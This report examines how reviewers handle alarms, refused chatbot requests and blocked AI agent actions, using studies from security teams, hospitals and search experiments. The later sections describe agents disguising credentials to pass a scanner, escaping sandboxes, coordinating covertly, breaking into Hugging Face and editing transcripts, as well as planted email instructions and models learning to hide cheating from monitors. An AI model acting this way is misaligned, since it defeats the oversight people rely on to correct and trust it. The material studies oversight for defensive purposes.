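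Other evidence from practice also shows people keeping decisions for themselves. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. The largest share of queries, 31%, was about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued language models for routine work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

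Tests in which the model decides by itself give some support to that caution. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a network, 225 of which belonged to the attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating an alert. The researchers tested five common agent designs, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

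An especially common mistake was that agents often closed an alert because a search returned nothing, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one set-up, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which implies that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or roughly 1%. That is a very good result, but attacks made up 18% of the test alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 belonged to an attack, as at the Illinois centre, fewer than one in 100 escalated alerts would involve an attack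 at the same error rates.

Of the 225 attack alerts in this test, 223 were about scanning. The commercial SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied would have counted most such alerts as unnecessary work, but in the recorded attack the scans were the early stages of a campaign that later sought greater privileges on the network. Whether an agent was wrong to dismiss one of these alerts depends on whether the SOC wants early warnings or only confirmed break-ins. A company that automates the review of refusals would have to make the same choice before it could measure how well the automation works.

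*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports better results for agents that had less to work with. In that 2026 benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified all 50 real attacks in a set of 100 alerts and misjudged 4 of the 50 harmless ones. Newer models may well do better. But an 8% false alarm rate on the 13,800 daily alerts that the Illinois blocker left over would still mean about 1,100 false alarms a day. Such a model would spare analysts more than nine alerts in ten, which would help them greatly but not solve the problem.

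In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a language model as an alert filter in a simulated network modelled on Google's. The model removed 90% of the false positives it was shown, but also 31–44% of the attacks. An AI company might accept such losses if nobody would otherwise review refusals, but they would be harder to defend if the model were closing cases that people would otherwise have read.

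### How a typed request differs from a scan

As with the alerts SOCs handle, most refusals don't need a person's attention, a large share have an innocent explanation, and a stored record can become valuable weeks later. But SOCs ignore failed attacks for a reason that doesn't apply to refusals. They know that a great many of the attempts are hostile, and ignore them anyway because such attempts are so common and take the attacker almost no effort.

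Yang and colleagues found that, among attacking addresses that had made at least five connections, about two thirds connected at such regular intervals that a program was probably responsible. Three quarters of all attacking addresses were active on only one day. A program that tries every address on a network isn't targeting anyone in particular, so a SOC learns very little about its owner from a connection attempt.

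A person who types a request has usually put some effort into it and described what they want. If they mean harm, the refusal is much more informative than a blocked scan, and they may try elsewhere. But they probably don't mean harm. SOCs leave blocked scans unread, but an AI company that leaves refusals unread needs a separate justification, which is that nearly all refused requests are innocent. That justification is weaker for the kinds of request where more of the people asking mean harm.

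Some refused requests resemble scans. A script that sends thousands of prompts at regular intervals takes little effort to run and may belong to a safety tester. The timing test that Yang and colleagues used could help separate this traffic from prompts typed by people, and a company could then throttle or group the automated requests without losing much information.

Mistakes about chatbot users do more harm than mistakes about internet addresses. If a SOC wrongly blocks an address for a while, its owner may not notice, but a chatbot user could lose an account or have a stranger read about their illness or fears. A scan record is mostly addresses, ports and times, so Yang and colleagues could do most of their analysis with the addresses replaced by codes. A reviewer can't judge a refused request without reading at least some of what the person wrote.

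SOCs can also find out when they were wrong, because they monitor the computers that attackers are trying to reach. A successful attack often leaves traces there, and if the software misses it, the owner of a stolen account may complain. That is how Teuwen and Zambon could compare 30 million alerts with 42 incidents. But when a chatbot refuses someone who then gets the answer from a library or another company's model, the first company can't see any resulting harm, and it may never learn which of the refusals it ignored mattered.

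## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who review them?

Frequent false alarms use up reviewers' time, lead them to distrust the alarms, and make real cases so rare among the alarms that reviewers overlook them. People often call all three problems alarm fatigue, but they need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers lets them spend more time on each alarm but doesn't make real cases any less rare.

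Suppose a reviewer at the invented service with 10 million accounts spends five minutes on each account that had a request refused. The reviewer can check 96 accounts in an eight-hour day. One in 1,250 of these accounts belongs to someone with a harmful plan, so the reviewer will come across such a person about once every 13 working days. If the company has too few reviewers and each has to check 480 accounts a day, each account gets one minute.

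Most of the evidence on how frequent false alarms affect reviewers comes from hospitals, psychology laboratories and security teams. The experiments used mammograms, letters on a screen and security alerts, not refused chatbot requests, so any conclusion about reviewers at AI companies is an inference.

### A simulated security team

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test with 52 volunteers from a North Carolina university, recruited mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses. They played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss alerts. Each alert reported that someone had logged in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, too quickly to have travelled between them. Innocent explanations included use of a mobile device or a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

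One group judged 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other judged 7 true and 43 false. No participant knew the proportions or learned whether their answers were right. The researchers discarded the data of one person who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
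| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% comes from a smaller share of the alarms being true, rather than from worse judgement. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones in both sets will have a precision of 80% with the first set and 39% with the second.

People who saw mostly false alarms took about 40% longer. They may have seen too few true alarms to learn what one looks like, or false alarms may take longer to judge, which the study did not check. One person in this group reported escalating doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

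The difference in true alarms caught was not statistically significant, but the second group's mean was lower (69% against 78%). That group had only seven true alarms to catch, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, and months of false alarms could have effects that don't appear in that time.

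### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the best measurements of long exposure to frequent alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. About 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, roughly one every eight minutes.

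Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Many of the true alarms didn't need action either, and security teams would call these benign triggers. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. The evidence that staff stop responding comes partly from accidents. In 2010 a patient at an American hospital had a cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, that a hospital accreditation body reported for 2009 to 2012. Some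 of these may have involved alarms that staff had switched off or that never sounded, so fatigue may not explain all of them.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes a study in which alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43% after nurses adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15%. In another study it covers, alarms increased after staff tailored the settings to each patient. It is unclear whether patients fared better, because the studies rarely measured it. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found little direct evidence on whether such programmes improve nurses' watch over patients or keep working over time.

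### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8%. An override can be reasonable, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at what happened to patients.

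A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are fatigued. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They suggest identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They argue that fatigued doctors should dismiss all types of alert at similar rates, so if doctors wrongly dismiss only one type, its design may be at fault. An AI company could compare dismissal rates across topics in the same way. If reviewers dismissed 99% of refusals about explosives and 60% of those about hacking, they would at least be telling the two apart.

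Warnings can be useful even if doctors ignore most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But one warning that was nearly impossible to override delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were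 repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced.

These results suggest that clinicians ignored reminders because they got too many uninformative ones, not simply because they had become less responsive over time. But ignoring reminders may also have added to their number, because a vaccine reminder is likely to come back if the clinician ignores it.

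Learning to distrust alarms that are often wrong can be reasonable. In earlier laboratory studies summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. When they could not check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. A manager who asks reviewers only whether they feel tired could miss this distrust. One hospital worker quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on the alerts.

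### Missing things because they are rare

People can overlook a rare target even when they have plenty of time and no alarm to distrust. In a 2005 study by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Later experiments with untrained people have found miss rates of 40% or more for rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

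Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected to find them. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, though the researchers thought it unlikely that the radiologists had tried harder there than with apparently real patients.

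Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from other things, but wanted more evidence before calling something a target. If that is right, more training in what a target looks like would not solve the problem by itself. The size of the shift is uncertain because small studies reported larger effects than big ones and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

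There are other explanations for the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of them to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many are hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance. But people may not use that chance. In the simulated security team, participants could go back to any alarm but changed only 10 of 2,704 decisions.

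The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Harmful accounts make up 0.08% of the refused accounts in the invented service, and any one kind of harmful plan would be rarer still.

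### The alert at Target

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that the company's new malware detector had raised alerts while the theft could still have been stopped, and that a monitoring team in Bangalore had passed them on to Target's security staff in Minneapolis. The staff did not act in time, and Target later said they had looked at the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up.

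The case doesn't establish alarm fatigue, though people often cite it as an example. The staff may have been swamped, or they may have distrusted a new tool, misread a vague alert or lacked a clear rule about who should act. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received that week and how they handled them. The case does show that a correct alert, even one a person has already escalated, can fail to stop an attack.

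### What differs when the alarm is a refused request

When harmful requests are rare, reviewers could become too lenient, as the mammogram study suggests, or too suspicious. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of research proposals and asked which were unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. Caruso and colleagues describe feedback as a likely reason studies disagree. People who learn after each decision whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while people without feedback sometimes widen their idea of what counts as one.

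Reviewers could grow more suspicious over time, because judging a refused request is more like judging a research proposal than finding a T on a screen, and because they rarely learn what a user went on to do. But the feedback they do get probably comes from senior staff who reject weak escalations, which would teach them to escalate less. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will err only by escalating too much or only by escalating too little.

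Reviewers also have to read disturbing material. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled graphic descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide to help OpenAI build a safety filter. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which their employer disputed. One worker described recurring visions afterwards. People who review refused requests would read similar text. False alarms add to the strain when the harmless request is graphic, such as a novelist's request for help with a torture scene.

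### Planted cases, second readers and smaller queues

A company can plant test cases in the review queue, as airports do when they project images of guns into X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. Planted requests for bomb recipes might therefore not help reviewers notice requests from a stalker.

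The number of planted cases also matters. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, about a sixth or more of the displays were planted, while Evans and colleagues planted so few cancers that radiologists continued to miss 30% of them. If one in ten of a reviewer's 96 daily cases were planted, the planted ones would take up nearly 50 minutes of the day. Even a few would be useful for a different purpose, because they would let the company estimate how many harmful requests its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from real refusals.

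Two reviewers who both expect harmless cases would probably miss some of the same harmful ones, so adding a second reader would help less than if their errors were independent. If each independently missed 30% of harmful cases, both would miss only 9%. According to Becker and colleagues, one laboratory study found that a second searcher reduced the misses caused by targets being rare, and another found that it didn't. A second reader who sees only escalated cases can correct false alarms but can't recover anything the first reader dismissed.

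Rotation, which moves reviewers to other work after a set time, might help with wandering attention and would limit how much disturbing text each person reads in one stretch. But it doesn't make harmful cases more common in the queue. It may also expose more people to the disturbing text, and each would have less practice reviewing it.

A fixed order of checks may help reviewers who are short of time. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) watched five junior analysts at a commercial security operations center carry out 400 investigations, including some of attacks the researchers had planted. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. In the group's earlier work, analysts who followed a set sequence of checks had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly.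 Reviewers of a refused request might start with the surrounding conversation and earlier refused requests from the same account.

Smaller queues are the most promising remedy because they can help with all three problems. Showing reviewers one case per account, instead of a new alert for every refusal, would remove the kind of repeated alerts that Ancker and colleagues linked to lower acceptance. Stricter rules for what enters the queue also raise the share of harmful cases in it. At Fal, reviewers confirmed most of the high-confidence image flags, so neither distrust nor the rarity of harmful cases should be much of a problem for those flags.

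A stricter rule leaves out some harmful cases, but reviewers may still find nearly as many if they recognise a larger share of the cases they see. In the invented service, the queue of all refused accounts contains 80 harmful cases, and reviewers who recognised half of them would find 40. The queue of accounts with three similar refusals is much shorter and contains 40 harmful cases. Reviewers who recognised 90% of those would find 36, with about a hundredth of the work. Both recognition rates are guesses, and a company would have to plant test cases in each queue to measure the real rates.

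## What does a blocked action say about the model itself?

A single blocked action reveals little about the model, because an honest mistake, a badly written rule and a hijacked agent can all leave the same entry in the log. But the developer can often find the cause by reading the agent's instructions and reasoning and running the task again. A reviewer can't use a similar test to find out what a user meant to do with a refused request. Blocks are therefore usually more useful evidence than refusals, as long as someone investigates them.

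### How an agent's action gets blocked

Some blocks come from fixed rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own coding agents, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A block under such a policy shows which destination the agent tried to reach, but not why.

Other blocks depend on a judgement about the particular action. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files freely, because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including web requests and most commands, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and deliberately cautious. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Anthropic's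 tests, and the last is the second column divided by the first.

| | Benign actions flagged | Overeager actions caught | Invented data thefts caught | Likelihood ratio, overeager actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 11 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% | about 200 |

A flag from the first stage is much weaker evidence than a final block, so a log that mixed the two would be hard to interpret. Even final blocks are mostly mistaken if dangerous actions are rare enough. About one block in six is correct if one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is overeager, and about one block in 50 is correct if the rate is one in 10,000.

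When the classifier missed an overeager action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode did far worse in an outside stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers ran it through 128 scenarios that varied how risky a task was and how much it could affect. It blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (19.0%) and 22 of 111 that didn't (19.8%), so in this test a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Another Claude model judged the actions, with human checks, and the scenarios may have included more borderline cases than ordinary work does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ratio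 of 200 holds everywhere.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, a second agent that decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

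In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts caused by planted instructions. On a sample of real requests that people had approved, it approved 99.1%. Those past approvals are poor proof that the other 0.9% were blocked by mistake, because people approve a lot without thinking. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic also reports a study in which a vendor replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

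### One log entry, five explanations

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder on a shared server and the software stops it. The table gives five explanations and the further evidence that would support each.

| Cause | What happened | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent took the folder for its own test copy | Its reasoning calls the folder temporary, and it stops when corrected |
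| Over-strict rule | The user asked for the deletion, but a rule forbids all deletions there | The user's instruction names the folder |
| Overeagerness | The disk was full and the agent needed space to finish its task | The user never mentioned deleting anything, and the reasoning is about finishing |
| Planted instructions | An email the agent read told it to delete the folder | The agent read the email just before, and other agents that read it tried the same thing |
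| Unintended goal | The folder held evidence that the agent had cheated | The deletion doesn't help the task, or the reasoning mentions avoiding detection |

The user's instruction is usually the quickest thing to check, and it can show that the rule was at fault. To recognise planted instructions, a reviewer also needs a record of what the agent read. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email search that returns a message telling the agent to delete a project folder "to clear the cache". They recommend logging which documents an agent retrieved, where each came from and whether it had changed recently. A document that repeatedly appears shortly before violations is suspicious, as is a tool that normally returns data but suddenly returns commands. Auto mode already has a separate detector that scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. If a block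 immediately followed such a warning, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect the document before the model.

The agent's reasoning can be more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because that attempt contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and tried again, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was to get around the scanner. Those statements rule out an honest mistake as the explanation for the second attempt.

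A reviewer can't always count on such frankness. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intent, since the model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. The auto mode classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't use it to argue for approval, but whoever investigates a block still needs that reasoning in the log.

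The agent's next action is often the best evidence. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the restriction, so trying again is normal. A second attempt is worrying if it keeps the danger and only makes it harder to detect. Counting blocks doesn't distinguish these cases, because three blocks in a row might come from increasingly cautious alternatives or from repeated attempts to disguise the same forbidden action.

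These causes can also combine. OpenAI told the same long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, its internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked this, so the model spent about an hour finding a way out and then posted the results. It was following benign instructions, so this was neither an attack nor a goal of its own. OpenAI says earlier models had given up on that step, which suggests that the important change was the model's persistence.

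### What a developer can do that a reviewer of users can't

A developer can put the same model back in the same situation. After pausing access to the long-running model, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, explored other machines assigned to the same user and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees.

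A developer can also test a model by changing one condition at a time, which isn't possible with a person whose request a chatbot refused. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during such an evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

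Failing to reproduce a fault in replays is weak evidence that the fault has gone, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and OpenAI notes that it could not reconstruct the original environments perfectly. If a model misbehaves once in 200 runs, ten replays would probably all look fine.

The developer also has the logs, at least for agents it runs itself, but the detailed record of a customer's agents may be on the customer's systems. Even a developer's own logs can be incomplete or wrong. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. A log that an agent can edit is unreliable when the agent has something to hide, so the record of blocked actions should be kept where the agent can't write to it.

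Finally, one discovery can lead to a fix for every copy of a model, because the copies have the same training. If one of them tends to search for stray passwords after a login error, the others probably do too, whereas two people who type the same refused request may have nothing else in common. Developers can also retrain a model, which they can't do with users. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer.

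### Thousands of identical, harmless blocks

The obvious objection is that most blocks are dull. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, agents that took a million actions a day would produce about 700 denials a day, which would take 58 hours to review at five minutes each. Reviewers would probably stop reading carefully after a week of denials for downloading ordinary software from a site missing from the approved list.

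Repetition is less of a problem here than with refusals, because repeated blocks often have one cause. Suppose 600 of the 700 come from that missing site. A reviewer could read a handful, add the site to the list and eliminate the rest. But if 600 people had asked a chatbot the same dangerous question, reading five of their requests would reveal very little about the intentions of the other 595. The effort of reviewing blocks therefore depends more on the number of different causes than on the number of blocks.

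However, sorting blocks only by the rule that stopped them could hide a serious case. Of the 600 agents that tried to reach the site, 599 might have been downloading software and one uploading a customer's files. It is safer to group blocks by the rule, the kind of action and what the agent did next, then read a few from each group and every block that fits no group. The reviewer should also check what else a looser rule would allow, because any uploads it lets through won't appear among the blocks.

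The argument is weakest when the developer does nothing with what it learns. If nobody corrects the faulty rule, the same 600 blocks return every day and the log becomes as tiring to review as any other queue. Security teams usually ignore failed attacks unless they come from inside the network, and an agent is always inside. But that exception is useful only while attempts from inside are rare enough for someone to follow them up.

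### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to exchange information without permission. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. By then the agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage.

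The security team closed one route the agents had used to gain extra privileges and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the message board, and a few days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand how significant it was. They had closed a security hole without recognising that the agents would look for another. When the software stops an action, both the weakness the agent tried to exploit and its reason for trying need to be investigated. A security team will naturally look into the weakness, but somebody who works on the model's training has to be told about the reason.

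OpenAI was already monitoring its agents' reasoning in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The reviewer that approves Codex's actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it wasn't running either.

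The company has since connected its monitoring to automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would be harsh if applied to users' accounts, but a paused evaluation can be restarted, and nobody is wrongly accused if the alert is false.

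METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI committed to tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and released six reports of cases from the previous six months.

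### The visits to US government websites

Nine days later, on 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials, reached private information or changed anything.

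The company discovered this during an ongoing review of how its agents had used the internet in training and evaluation. It is notifying organisations when it finds that an agent may have affected their systems, and stresses that a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident.

Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, made the more serious discovery that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a website belonging to the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence that it affected its website or databases. Transluce had found new details of the agents' activities on government sites in data on the open web, and told OpenAI about them. It also found misuse of sites belonging to other federal agencies and five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI's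 agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

A log of blocked actions might have contained none of this. The financial and census information was public, so there was no obvious reason for software to stop an agent from reading it. The attempted hack failed, but it was stopped at the target's end, not the agent's. A log of blocks includes only actions that someone thought to forbid, just as a refusal log leaves out the harmful requests that a model answered. OpenAI had to review the actions its agents had been allowed to take, and an outside lab still found something OpenAI had not announced.

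Huamani and Burke don't describe any harm from these visits, some of which may have been ordinary research by agents that should not have been online. But a company that waited for evidence of harm would have had nothing to disclose, and the affected agencies would have been less likely to check their own systems.

### When a model refuses unexpectedly

When a model refuses a task it normally completes, the refusal can also be evidence about the model or about what it has read. Suppose a company's agent processes 10,000 invoices a week and refuses ten of them. If the ten have nothing in common, the refusals are probably mistakes. If eight came from one supplier, somebody should open those invoices, because they may contain hidden instructions that the model recognised and declined to follow. Those refusals would be a sign that the model worked properly and that someone may be attacking the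 company. The document log that Zhang and colleagues recommend would make this pattern easy to find.

A training fault, by contrast, would make refusals rise across many unrelated invoices at about the time the company switched to a new version of the model. The developer could run the same invoices through the old version. If the old version accepts them, the supplier isn't the problem. The company should also check whether it changed its own instructions to the model at the same time.

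Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another declined after reading that other agents had gained control of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI doesn't give a date for that refusal, but agents first ran commands on those machines on 11 July, and the security alert that led to the incident's discovery came on 19 July. A monitor that flagged unusual refusals might have revealed the incident several days earlier.

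The agents told no one what the others were doing, and Axios reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI. Some agents refused while others running the same model carried out the attack, which shows that copies of a model with the same tendencies can behave differently. One well-behaved run is therefore poor evidence about the rest, and the refusals did not mean that the model was safe.

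OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. If that works, a refusal during an evaluation will often mean the task is faulty, so evaluators will have good reason to read refusals they might otherwise have counted as failures.

### Training a model not to trigger the alarm

A developer who has a monitor that detects misbehaviour can train the model against it by lowering the model's score whenever the monitor raises a flag. Flags will become rarer, but the model may either stop misbehaving or learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and training favours whichever scores higher.

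Suppose a completed task earns one point and a flag costs two. The task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, while cheating always succeeds. If the monitor flags open cheating 90% of the time and disguised cheating 10% of the time, the average scores are:

- honest attempt: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- open cheating: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- disguised cheating: 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

Training would first discourage open cheating, as the developer wanted. But if the model ever tried the disguised kind, training would reinforce it. A penalty of 20 points would lower the score for disguised cheating to −1, so honest work would score higher until the model found a disguise that the monitor caught only 1% of the time. Disguised cheating would then score 0.8 again. Meanwhile, the developer would see flags fall from 90% of cheating runs to 10% or 1% and might conclude that the problem was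 nearly solved.

Experiments that OpenAI published in 2025 found both effects. A model that monitored another model's reasoning during programming tasks caught far more cheating than a monitor that could see only its actions. Adding the monitor's judgement to the training score helped at first. With enough training, however, most of the cheating continued, and the model stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, which had been the developer's best evidence.

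The incentive to cheat is strongest when honest work has little chance of success. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the Hugging Face incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that training had then reinforced these attempts. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do one, reduces the advantage of cheating without teaching the model anything about the monitor.

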